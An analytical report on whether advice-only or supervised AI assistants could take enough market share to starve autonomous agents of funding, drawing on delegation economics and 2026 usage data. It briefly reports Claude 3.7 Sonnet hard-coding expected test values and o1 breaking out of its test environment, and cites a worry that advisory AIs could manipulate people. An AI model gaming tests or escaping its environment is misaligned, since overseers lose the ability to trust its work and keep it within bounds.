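# Can narrowly motivated AI assistants win enough of the market to starve autonomous agents?

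## What the proposal is and what it would have to achieve

Some artificial intelligence (AI) products give information and leave the user to act on it, as when a chatbot explains a tax rule but the taxpayer does the filing. Others open web pages, write and run programs, send messages and spend money. People who study the risks of advanced AI worry most about systems that would pursue open-ended goals for months without anyone checking each step, because such a system could do great damage before anyone noticed a fault. Most proposals for dealing with that danger rely on law, treaties or better training methods. The proposal examined here, which this report calls the market-dominance route, hopes to use sales instead. If an AI with limited powers or limited aims served its customers so well that it took most of the market, developers of unrestricted agents would run short of revenue, and later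 of investors, computing power and staff, and their product would come late or never.

The proposal is attractive because no legislature has to act. Autonomous agents would lose their market if enough customers preferred narrowly motivated assistants. Whether customers would depends a good deal on which assistant is competing with which agent.

### Three ways to book a trip

An advice-only assistant answers, explains or predicts, and leaves every action to a person. For someone planning a week in Lisbon, it compares flights, warns that the cheap fare is non-refundable and suggests a part of town to stay in. The traveller then goes to the airline's site and pays.

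A supervised agent carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a calendar, while a person sets the task and can approve, interrupt or review the agent's work. For example, a traveller booking a trip gives the agent her dates and budget. The agent searches for options, fills in names and passport numbers, and waits at the payment page until she agrees.

An autonomous agent pursues open-ended goals over long periods with little or no human review of individual actions. Suppose the traveller asks it to manage her travel for the year and gives it her payment card. It books her trip to Lisbon, moves the flight when a meeting is postponed, argues with the hotel about a refund and starts on the next trip without consulting her, so she first learns what it has done from her bank statement.

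Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* distinguishes agents from scripts using the example of booking a flight to New York. A program that follows a fixed list of steps may sometimes work, but it gets stuck or buys the wrong ticket once the airline changes its booking procedure. By that standard, a system is an agent only to the extent that it keeps pursuing its goal when circumstances change. People often call scripts agents too, so sales figures for "agents" may include them.

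Many designs lie between these products. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sort systems into five levels according to how much of a program's course the AI model determines:

- The program prints the model's answer, and the model has no influence on what happens next.
- The model picks between branches that a programmer wrote in advance.
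- The model chooses which tool to run and with what inputs, for instance a flight search for certain dates.
- The model controls the loop: after each step it determines whether to continue and what to do next, using functions that people supplied.
- The model writes new code and the system runs it. Here, in their scheme, control passes from the human to the system.

A seller can therefore loosen the limits on a product in small steps, none of which looks like the launch of an autonomous agent. The scale does not match the three travel products exactly, because it ignores how long a system runs and whether anyone reviews its work. A coding assistant that writes a script and runs it while a programmer watches seems to reach the top level, yet it is a supervised agent. Mitchell and colleagues narrow their target to systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints".

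Their case against such systems is a structured judgement that doesn't draw on accident rates. They collected product descriptions, surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the claimed benefits and harms by the value at stake. They found that risks to safety, security and privacy grew as users ceded control, and they conclude that semi-autonomous systems offer the better balance. But they also found that the possible benefits for efficiency and assistance grow with autonomy. Customers pay for those benefits, which is a problem for anyone who hopes the market will favour restraint.

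### What a system may do and what it aims at

A seller can restrict an AI's actions, for example by giving it no way to send messages or make payments. A seller can also try to restrict its aims. A narrowly motivated system aims only to complete the task or answer the question it receives, and has no wider goals for the world. A seller can use either restriction alone or both together.

| | Aims only at the task or question given | Has wider goals for the world |
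|---|---|---|
| May only answer | A route planner that shows three ways to the airport | An oracle that picks its answers for their effect on what readers do later |
| May act | A bot that bids in one auction up to a set price, then stops | A money-maximizer with a bank account and no end date |

Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals, belongs in the same cell as the route planner.

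The auction bot shows that a narrowly motivated system can still act on its own. It spends real money without anyone approving each bid, but its aim ends with the auction. In a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler likewise describes AI services as doing something that someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". His description leaves open whether a person or the software carries out the final action.

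Banning a system from acting also does not guarantee that its aims are narrow. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), the long technical report that followed the talk, repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that some question-answering systems might recruit people as unwitting tools. A system with plans of its own could carry them out through the people who act on its answers.

Narrow motivation is different from narrow ability. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's online essay on AI policy, *Keep the Future Human*, treats autonomy, generality and capability as separate features, and counts an auction bot as autonomous but neither general nor highly capable. Drexler's example of a narrowly motivated system that could still be highly capable is a translation service that draws on deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering and applies all of it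 to translating. If such systems are feasible, a seller could limit a product's aims without making it less capable, and the market-dominance route needs something like this.

Of the two limits, outsiders can check the one on access much more easily than the one on aims. Whether a program can use a payment card depends on what it is connected to. A trained model's aims are much harder to establish, and they may not be the ones its developer asked for. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released that year. Given programming tasks with tests to pass, the model sometimes returned the expected test values directly instead of solving the general problem. This shows that a narrow instruction may not produce a system that aims at what the instruction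 meant, though the behavior is a long way from having designs on the world.

### From tool AI to bounded services

The modern argument began in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to build AI with safe goals. In a passage that a forum user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he accused the institute of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best and lets the driver ignore it.

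Karnofsky described both designs as two-step programs. Each first calculates which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool displays A, along with its likely consequences and other options that scored well. Karnofsky thought that in nearly all modern software, programmers could separate the two steps and leave out the execution. He expected a very capable AI in tool mode to be "far more safe" and still extraordinarily useful. His tool had no goals at all, unlike an AI that has its own goals but is locked in a box. It was thus restricted in both its goals and its actions, which may be one reason why people still confuse the two restrictions.

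Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that no program can score every possible action on hard problems, so a useful adviser needs powerful machinery for searching and for modelling the world and the user. Even "explain the plan", stated formally, is an instruction to select outputs by their effect on the user's beliefs, which begins to look like a goal concerning the user. Human approval may also be a weak filter. If an adviser proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted, and so have to accept the advice on faith or reject it.

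Yudkowsky also objected on commercial grounds. Karnofsky had expected AI to naturally take the form of advice because software usually works that way. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without asking. A computer reallocates memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix and a trading program places orders within microseconds. Designers keep a person in the loop when the benefits of human input outweigh the drawbacks, which is usually not the case.

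Each man got something right. The chatbots that made AI a mass product after 2022 mainly answered questions, much as Karnofsky had pictured. By 2025 OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were all promoting agents, which *Aren't AIs just tools?* attributes to demand from users and excitement among investors. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, had already stopped believing that the tool-agent distinction explained why so few experts worried about AI. In a longer companion document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he added a technical reason. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, went further and argued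 that agents would outcompete them.

Drexler's report proposed restricting an AI's aims instead of its actions. He described general intelligence as coming from a large collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and medical research, each with a bounded job. One of these services develops new services. Agents would still exist, as one class of product. Drexler expected AI to take direct control wherever speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading. He expected people to keep making strategic decisions, because an AI that can decide well can also give them a good list of options.

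Drexler also came closer than Karnofsky or Yudkowsky to the market-dominance route. He argued that practical incentives to build general, self-modifying agents "appear surprisingly weak", since bounded services could supply everything that customers want. But weak demand for an AI that rewrites itself and pursues its own projects is little evidence of weak demand for one that books flights or maintains a firm's software. Drexler also thought it likely that somebody would build a general agent anyway "unless actively prevented", because many people dream of doing so and advanced services would make it easier.

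The other advocates of tools also relied on prohibition to stop autonomous agents, whereas the market-dominance proposal relies on sales. Karnofsky recommended security measures against programmers who might launch an agent to gain power. Aguirre wants society to close the "Gates" to uncontrollable general AI, partly by capping computing power, and expects a large tool industry to flourish with them closed.

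### The four links

For sales to do that, four things must happen in sequence. Buyers must prefer the restricted product, its seller must keep it restricted, rivals' lost sales must reduce their research funding, and the reduction must be large enough and last long enough to matter. Because the plan needs all four, it is less likely to succeed than any single step. If each step had a hypothetical 70 per cent chance of happening, given that the earlier ones had happened, all four would happen about 24 per cent of the time.

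The condition that buyers prefer assistants would fail if customers who could choose freely moved their spending to autonomous agents. Spending matters more than user numbers because an assistant with a billion free users may take no revenue from agents. For a long time, hardly anyone tried to measure the commercial appeal of agents. In July 2024, *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?*, a page on the wiki of the research group AI Impacts, contained only one substantive sentence, which claimed that AI systems with their own preferences would probably often be commercially desirable compared with tools.

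*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, estimates how much faster an economy would grow with agents. It simulates growth from 2025 to 2045 in a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", where it can replace them. Across many simulations, annual growth is on average 3.8 percentage points higher in the Agent World, with a median gap of 2.6 points. Much of that gap follows from the model's assumptions that human population growth limits the economy only in the Tool World and that agents are safe. Firms don't buy software to raise national growth, so the estimate is better evidence of why governments and investors might be tempted by agents than of what customers would prefer.

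The winning company could abandon its restraint by adding actions to its product, perhaps one of Mitchell and colleagues' levels at a time. Customers could also turn the product into an agent themselves. They would need only a scaffold, which is ordinary software that feeds a model's answers back to it and executes them. By Karnofsky's own two-step description, a programmer can replace "execute A" with "display A", so another programmer can change it back. Readers of the 2012 exchange raised this objection at once.

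To test whether lost sales hurt research on agents, one could look at the budgets of companies losing customers to the restricted product. Lost sales would not be hurting that research if the companies' spending on agents held steady or rose because investors were betting on future sales, a parent company was covering the losses, or an army was paying. They would also fail to slow progress on agents if research on the winning assistant produced better agents as a by-product.

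The last link depends on what "starve" means. Here it means cutting the money, computing power and talent for a technology enough to stop it or delay it substantially. Stopping autonomous agents would require keeping every capable developer short of resources indefinitely, including those who do not care about profit. Delaying them would be much easier. If progress were proportional to spending, cutting a fraction *c* of the budget for *T* years would set the work back by *c* × *T* years, so halving the money for four years would delay it by two. The actual delay could be shorter, since a developer on a tight budget will drop its least promising projects first, and funding may surge later. If a capable autonomous agent still arrived roughly when it was expected before the cut, that would be evidence that the cut had not worked.

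A delay of that size could still be useful. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from step risk, which comes with a single transition such as inventing a technology. On this analysis, superintelligent AI probably carries the largest step risk, so delaying it by a year might lower the total risk even if other dangerous technologies keep advancing. A delay of hundreds or thousands of years would probably be unwise, because humanity would then face threats such as advanced nanotechnology without superintelligent help. The market-dominance route could therefore be useful without abolishing autonomous agents, provided it holds them back for some years and people use that time to make them safer.

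## What a buyer gains by letting AI act

Assistants can take the market from agents only if buyers prefer them. The obvious attraction of an agent is that it does work an assistant would leave to the buyer. Whether the labor saved is worth the money depends on what the agent costs to run and how often it makes expensive mistakes.

### When delegation pays

Take a customer who can either do a task herself with an AI's advice (A) or delegate it to an AI (D). On average, delegating leaves her better off when

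w(tA − tD) > (cD − cA) + L(eD − eA)

On the left, w is the value of an hour of her time and t is the hours she spends, so this side is the money she saves by working less. On the right, c is the cost of computing and e is the chance of a serious error, which would cost her L. Her time under delegation includes writing the instructions and checking the result.

Suppose an accountant whose time is worth $60 an hour needs two hours to reconcile a client's books with an AI's advice, but only half an hour if she delegates the work to an agent. Delegating saves her $90 of time, or $80 after paying $10 more for computing. If it also raises the chance of a serious error by four percentage points, she comes out ahead on average only if such an error would cost her less than $80 ÷ 0.04 = $2,000.

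The break-even loss depends much more on the agent's reliability than on the price of computing. If the agent's extra computing were free, the break-even loss would rise only to $2,250. Cutting its extra risk of error from four percentage points to two would double the break-even loss to $4,000, and cutting it to one would bring it to $8,000. Once the agent makes no more errors than the accountant does with advice, she should delegate however bad an error would be. Cheaper labour lowers the break-even loss, to only $500 at $20 an hour.

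The accountant can also reduce the risk of mistakes by spending more time checking the agent's work. Suppose a mistake would cost $3,000. Delegating then leaves her $40 worse off on average than taking advice. But if another half hour of checking cuts the extra risk from four percentage points to one, delegating leaves her $20 better off than taking advice. Supervised agents may therefore be the main threat to assistants long before anyone trusts autonomous ones.

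An agent can be worth using even if it decides less well than the buyer would. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes demand for agents as derived, meaning that people want the result, such as a list of gas grill prices, and get no pleasure from the agent's work itself. The paper predicts that people will use agents where the agent would decide better than they do, and also where it would decide somewhat worse but save them a great deal of effort.

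How much worse depends partly on how hard the customer's wishes are to convey. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the neighbourhood and much else, and several small mistakes in describing these wishes can lead to the wrong house. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect adoption to depend on how many dimensions a preference has. This makes advice-only products well suited to personal, complicated choices.

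Agents also make some jobs worth doing that wouldn't be worth doing with advice alone. Suppose a job is worth $100 to the accountant and would take her two hours even with good advice. She won't do it, because her time would cost $120. With an agent, half an hour of her time plus the computing costs $40, so the job is worth doing if she expects errors to cost less than $60. An inequality that compares two ways of doing the same task leaves out this demand.

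### Savings on matched tasks

Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, use a similar model to explain which tasks people hand over. Each task has a fixed cost f and a cost m for every step. An agent has the higher fixed cost, since the user must spell out the job and later review the output, but it saves effort on each step. It is the cheaper choice for tasks with more than

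s* = (f_agent − f_chat) ÷ (m_chat − m_agent)

steps. If instructing and checking an agent took ten minutes longer than asking a question, and each step then took two minutes less, delegation would pay from the sixth step on. Below that, a chatbot wins. Quick lookups should stay with assistants even when agents are good.

Yang and colleagues measured the savings by comparing two products of the AI search company Perplexity. Search answers questions with cited sources. Computer, which Perplexity launched in February 2026, also browses, runs code, creates files and works in outside services. Because people send easy questions to Search and hard jobs to Computer, the researchers compared 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same user had typed almost exactly the same opening request into both. The pairs came from 8,357 people. The researchers counted a Computer session only if it had carried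 out at least one action, such as running code or creating a file.

Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, against 33 seconds for Search. Yang and colleagues estimate that the average task would take a person 269 minutes with Search and 36 with Computer. Computer's models cost $4 to $10 a task, compared with $0.05 for Search, but the labour saved was worth far more, so the total cost fell by 94 per cent.

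The researchers estimated the 269 minutes by going through Computer's actions and assigning each one the time a skilled person might take, such as 15 minutes to write a file and five to run a command. This assumes that a person would follow the same steps as Computer, but they might find a shorter way or settle for a rougher result. The researchers also assumed that users spend ten minutes instructing and checking Computer, whatever the task. An AI model that saw only the requests gave a similar average for the manual work, 227 minutes, but that is an estimate too. The sample may lean towards tasks that suit an agent, because people may send the same request to both products after Search has disappointed them.

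PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* calls the matched design sound but warns that it cannot remove the company's interest in the outcome. The direction of the result is still fairly safe, because Yang and colleagues calculate that Computer would stay cheaper on average even if they had overstated how long the tasks take by hand sixteenfold.

That calculation leaves out the cost of errors, which the accountant's inequality includes. At $46 an hour, the wage the researchers use for business tasks, and with about $7 of extra computing, delegation saves roughly $192 per task. If delegation adds four percentage points to the risk of an error, it is worthwhile only when an error would cost less than about $4,800. That threshold would drop to about $920 if the estimated manual times were four times too high. An agent can therefore be far cheaper to use and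 still be a bad choice for a task where mistakes are expensive.

Yang and colleagues scored how dissatisfied users seemed from what they did next, such as correcting the answer or asking again. They found moderate or strong dissatisfaction after 1.3 per cent of Computer's responses and 2.9 per cent of Search's. That is encouraging for agents, but the study didn't measure errors directly, and users won't complain about errors they don't notice.

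Computer is also a supervised agent. In 38 per cent of sessions it paused to ask the user for something, most often for approval. The study therefore measures the gain from replacing advice with supervised action. Going further, to autonomous action, looks much less valuable. If oversight takes ten minutes, dropping it saves a $46-an-hour user less than $8 per task. If dropping it also raised the risk of an error by four percentage points, it would be worth doing only if an error cost less than about $190. A restricted product that acts under supervision could offer most buyers nearly all of the saving.

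The calculation is different for someone who wants to run many agents at once. If each task needs ten minutes of oversight, a person can supervise at most 48 tasks in an eight-hour day. A firm that wants a thousand tasks done a day has to hire more supervisors, check only a sample, or stop checking.

Long tasks offer the largest savings but are harder to delegate in full. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) used AI models to rate 18,796 tasks from 923 occupations. The estimated chance that an agent could do the whole task was highest for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Very short tasks are often part of physical or face-to-face work, while long ones tend to include some judgement, coordination or sign-off that needs a person. The models also estimated how long each task takes, so the 12-minute peak is based entirely on AI estimates.

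*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of how well agents operate ordinary computer software, found a similar pattern in actual performance. Agents had serious difficulty with 44 per cent of the tasks that take a skilled person under half an hour, and with 76 per cent of those that take over two hours. So tA − tD and eD − eA in the inequality tend to grow together. These figures date from June 2026 and agents have been improving quickly, so the exact percentages will probably go out of date sooner than the pattern.

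### From writing code to releasing software

A buyer who saves time on one task may not get more of what she ultimately wants. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to see how much of the gain from AI remains when the software is ready for use.

The comparison covers three generations of coding tools. The first, autocomplete, is the closest to advice because it suggests code as a developer types and she accepts or rejects each suggestion. The second is an agent that edits and runs code while she watches. The third is an agent that works alone on an assigned job and submits a finished change for her to review. It is still supervised, but it needs much less of her attention while it works.

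The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately. They compared changes in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The table shows the increase they attribute to each kind of tool, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to accept changes into the main program.

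| Output | Autocomplete | Agent the developer watches | Agent that works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | Not estimated |

Across the three generations combined, commits rose by about 180 per cent and releases by about 30 per cent. The 30 per cent comes entirely from autocomplete and the agents that developers watch, because the agents that work alone cannot publish releases. It therefore does not measure any contribution those agents made to finished software.

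Some of the increase in commits might come from developers adopting a tool at the start of a busy period. Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, but Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise of 23 per cent. Busy periods therefore can't explain most of the effect of agents on commits. The effect on releases is close to the Docker figure for commits, so it deserves less confidence.

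Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to people still having to review, combine and test the code. They model each stage of production as a mixture of the previous stage's output and new effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At one, extra code could keep raising output without limit, though by less each time. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 from the autocomplete data.

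With an elasticity that low, even unlimited code does only so much good. If θ is the weight of the previous stage's output and σ the elasticity, infinite output at one stage multiplies output at the next by at most

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

At the estimated θ of 0.75, the limit is 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, so even an infinite supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by no more than 59 per cent if the human effort there stayed the same. The agents exceed this limit because they also help at later stages. As AI takes over more of those stages, the gap between commits and releases should narrow.

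Even released software is worth little if nobody uses it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but each month's new apps collected roughly the same total number of user ratings as before. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. Either way, a company that depends on app sales has gained less from agents than its programmers' output suggests. A person who only wants a script for her own spreadsheet doesn't need to attract other users, so she gets the full benefit at once.

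### Do agents act better and learn better?

The economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* starts with human bottlenecks. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the program more than twice as fast. The better the software gets, the more the person holds it back, until the owner would gain by replacing her with an AI, even if the AI is worse in some respects.

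Gwern also doubts that the person adds much safety by then. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Much of this has turned out to be true. Agents have found customers, and *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that people mostly use OpenAI's agent Codex to get work done rather than to get advice. Demirer and colleagues' results are close to what Amdahl's law would predict. But people are still involved, as Computer's requests for approval and the developers' reviews show. Speed matters a great deal in trading and chess, and the outcome is soon known, but an accountant rarely loses a client by spending ten minutes on a check, and she may not discover a mistake for months. Gwern accepts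 that unusual situations, regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

He also gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only communicate, so it can match a tool when acting doesn't help and beat it when acting does. The proof assumes that the agent has learned to tell the two situations apart. Shahidi and colleagues list this skill, knowing when to act and when to defer to the customer, among the design problems that still need work. An agent without it will sometimes act when it should have asked, which raises e for the customer.

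Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to learn from learns faster. A program that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat would learn more from a second cat photo than from a hundredth dog photo. In a simple textbook case, choosing the examples cuts the number needed for an error rate of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). For an error rate of 1 per cent, ignoring constant factors, that is fewer than ten examples instead of about a hundred. Gwern cites the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games and became superhuman by playing against itself.

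The record here is more mixed. Language models acquired much of their general ability by predicting a huge, fixed collection of text, the passive kind of training that Gwern expected to fall behind. He later added a note that GPT-3, a model trained this way, had surprised him with its skill at imitating agents, and that this made him take more seriously the worry that a tool could contain an agent. Developers have since added reinforcement learning to improve their models' reasoning and use of software, which is closer to what he predicted. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It argues that training models to be effective also tends to make them more driven. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests.

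Even if Gwern is right about learning, a seller can train a model by letting it act and then sell it as an adviser. The model can choose its training examples or practise on a sealed-off computer without access to a customer's bank account. His argument is therefore a weak objection to limiting what a product may do after the sale, but a stronger one to avoiding this kind of training altogether to keep a model's aims narrow.

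### What a whole economy might gain

The case for delegation looks most impressive in Sytsma's growth model for RAND. In his Tool World, where AI only assists people, the economy's output Y is

Y = K^α × (A × LH)^(1 − α)

where K is the stock of machines and buildings, LH is the number of human workers, A is the level of technology and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, about a third. AI can raise output here only by helping researchers improve A. In his Agent World, AI also joins the workforce:

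Y = K^α × (A × (LH + ω × LAI))^(1 − α)

LAI is the number of AI agents, and ω is how much work one agent does compared with one person. If agents did as much work as half the human workforce and nothing else changed, output would rise at once by 1.5^(2/3) − 1, or about 31 per cent.

The larger difference builds up over time. Sytsma makes the number of agents proportional to the stock of computing hardware, so Agent World can add workers by buying computers, while Tool World can add them only as its population grows. Agents also do research, which speeds up technological progress. Starting at a date between 2026 and 2030, cheaper computing can also let firms run more agents on each unit of hardware.

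Sytsma ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, such as ω, which he varied between 1 and 10. The average gap of 3.8 points in annual growth and the median of 2.6 come from these runs. Tool World grew faster in about 2 per cent of the runs, because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

His report variously puts Agent World's economy in 2045 at about three times, about 3.6 times and nearly four times the size of Tool World's. All three figures are well above what you would expect from a typical run. If Tool World grew at 2 per cent a year, a steady gap of 3.8 points would make Agent World about 2.1 times as large after 20 years, and a gap of 2.6 points about 1.7 times. The median is the better guide to an ordinary outcome, because the higher figures probably reflect a few runs with explosive growth. In some runs, Agent World ends up several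 orders of magnitude larger.

Sytsma himself calls Agent World's lead unsurprising, because Tool World depends on population growth. To find an upper limit on growth, he assumes that agents and people are perfect substitutes in production. Demirer and colleagues found nearly the opposite in software, where more AI output was of limited use without more human effort. If other industries resemble software, the model overstates the gain from agents that can do only part of the work. Even in the model, the spectacular growth appears when agents make up over 90 per cent of researchers, while a share between 10 and 50 per cent brings only marginal improvements.

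The two worlds differ in general ability as well as autonomy. Tool World has only narrow, specialized systems, whereas agents in Agent World can do any work at least as well as the average person. Neither description fits a brilliant general adviser or a supervised agent such as Computer. The 3.8 points therefore measure the value of general ability and autonomy together, so a company that limits only its product's autonomy would give up less than that.

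By assuming that agents are safe, Sytsma in effect sets the error term in the accountant's inequality to zero. He also estimates that the unmodelled benefits of Tool World, such as safety and stability, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk, to make up for its slower growth until 2045. A government that feared a catastrophe might reasonably accept that loss, but a customer choosing software has little reason to count risks that fall on everyone else.

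How much a seller earns from an agent depends on competition as well as on the gain to society. The accountant's agent saves her $90 of time for $10 of extra computing. If several companies offer equally reliable agents, competition will push the price towards the cost of the computing, and she will keep most of the $80 difference. If only one company has a reliable agent, it could charge enough to take nearly all of the $80. The same gain to the economy could therefore leave agent developers with little profit or with a lot of money to spend on research.

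## What people and firms use and pay for

If agents save as much work as Yang and colleagues estimate, many customers should already be choosing them over assistants. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell both, published detailed figures on how people use their products, and Anthropic also disclosed its revenue before selling shares to the public. Assistants have far more users, but agents generate more text for businesses. Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, although the published figures don't separate agent sales from other sales.

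Almost all of this evidence comes from sellers who earn more when customers delegate more, and who choose what to publish. It is still valuable because it records what millions of people did with the products, and few outsiders have comparable data.

### Few users, most of the work

Johnston and colleagues compared use of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, with use of its agent, Codex, in the 28 days up to 11 June 2026. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. They calculated how many active users had tried Codex and how many of the output tokens came from it, separately for people on personal plans, people on plans for organisations, and OpenAI's own staff. Output tokens are the pieces of text a model generates, and their number roughly indicates how much work it does.

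| Group | Active users who used Codex | Output tokens from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

The two columns differ so much because Codex users outside OpenAI are few and very busy. If a fraction u of active users use Codex, and Codex generates a fraction s of all tokens, then

(s ÷ u) ÷ (1 − s)

is the average Codex user's output on Codex as a multiple of the average active user's output on ChatGPT. For organisations the multiple is about 10. For individuals it is about 20 or more, since u is below 0.01.

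Averages can hide heavy users in the same way. In firms where OpenAI knew people's job titles, the average engineer generated 26.8 per cent of her tokens with Codex, but engineers as a group generated 88.3 per cent of theirs with it. Such a gap would arise if, for example, three of ten engineers used only Codex, the other seven used only ChatGPT, and each Codex user generated 18 times as many tokens as each ChatGPT user. The average engineer's Codex share would then be 30 per cent, but Codex would account for 54 of every 61 tokens, or 89 per cent. Among lawyers at these firms, the average share was 1.9 per cent and the group's share was 17.6 per cent.

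Neither the number of users nor the number of tokens measures what the work is worth. Counting users gives someone who asks for a recipe once a month the same weight as an engineer who runs agents all day, while counting tokens gives the engineer far more weight, even if half of what her agents write is useless. OpenAI similarly warns in *Enterprise signals*, its regular statistics on business customers, that a short response can be highly valuable and a long one may add little.

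Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but Anthropic found that conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens. A pharmacist's question may need only a short answer. Token use is still some guide to value, since conversations about the work of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those about the worst-paid third. But the table does not establish that Codex provides 63 per cent of the value that organisations get from OpenAI.

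The two products also overlap, since ChatGPT can browse the web and run code, and people can chat with Codex. In the week before 11 June, 21.9 per cent of ChatGPT's turns (a turn is one stretch of work in response to a user's message) and 60.3 per cent of Codex's used at least one external tool. Looking up a web page counts as using a tool, so a ChatGPT turn that uses one may still only give advice. The table therefore shows how far people have moved to a product designed for delegation, which is only a rough measure of how much they delegate.

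### Agents beyond programming

The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and users also gave it bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues used an AI model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. By their estimates, the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request for more than eight hours of work rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent in May 2026. The estimates come from a small sample of users who let OpenAI train on their data, and they don't show whether Codex completed the work.

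OpenAI reports that Codex use grew fastest outside engineering. Since February 2026, the number of weekly users among its business customers had grown 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, and fivefold in engineering. These rates differ mostly because the groups started from different levels of use. Lawyers had hardly used Codex before, and the 1.9 per cent figure means that the average lawyer was still doing nearly everything in ChatGPT in June. Coding and operating computer systems accounted for nearly three quarters of the messages people sent to agents, while writing remained the most common use of ChatGPT.

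Use of agents can grow quickly, as it did among OpenAI's own staff. In January 2026 the company's lawyers and recruiters hardly used Codex. By early April it generated about 20 per cent of their tokens, and within another month about 75 per cent. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), Codex later generated more than 85 per cent of the average lawyer's or recruiter's tokens.

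Johnston and colleagues present this as an indication of what happens when the obstacles to adoption are small, and acknowledge that OpenAI is an unusual employer. Its staff can use AI without limit, know the products well and attended training sessions during a company-wide push to adopt Codex. A law firm has to pay for its tokens and decide whether an agent may open its clients' files. The 99.8 per cent figure is good evidence that agents can replace chatbots for nearly all kinds of office work, but weaker evidence that other employers would choose to replace them at market prices.

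Even at OpenAI, most employees do not run agents around the clock. The median employee had Codex running for two and a half hours on 11 June. The heaviest 1 per cent ran about 71 hours' worth a day, which requires several agents at once. Outside the company, about two thirds of Codex users never ran two agents at the same time during the week studied.

The gap in AI use between businesses is also widening. OpenAI ranks its business customers each month by output tokens per active user. In January 2026, the top tenth generated 2.6 times as many as firms in the middle of the ranking, and by June, 8.3 times as many. OpenAI suggests, perhaps rightly, that many of the typical firms still use simple chat assistants and have room to catch up. But a firm whose staff mostly need quick answers has little reason to catch up, however good agents become, and token counts don't show which firms are in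 this position and which are just slow to adopt agents. If many firms have such limited needs, an advice-only product could keep a substantial business market.

### How much freedom users give their agents

Codex users are delegating work, but a person can delegate a task and still control every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, has the most detailed evidence on how closely people supervise agents. Anthropic analysed sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, which then asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

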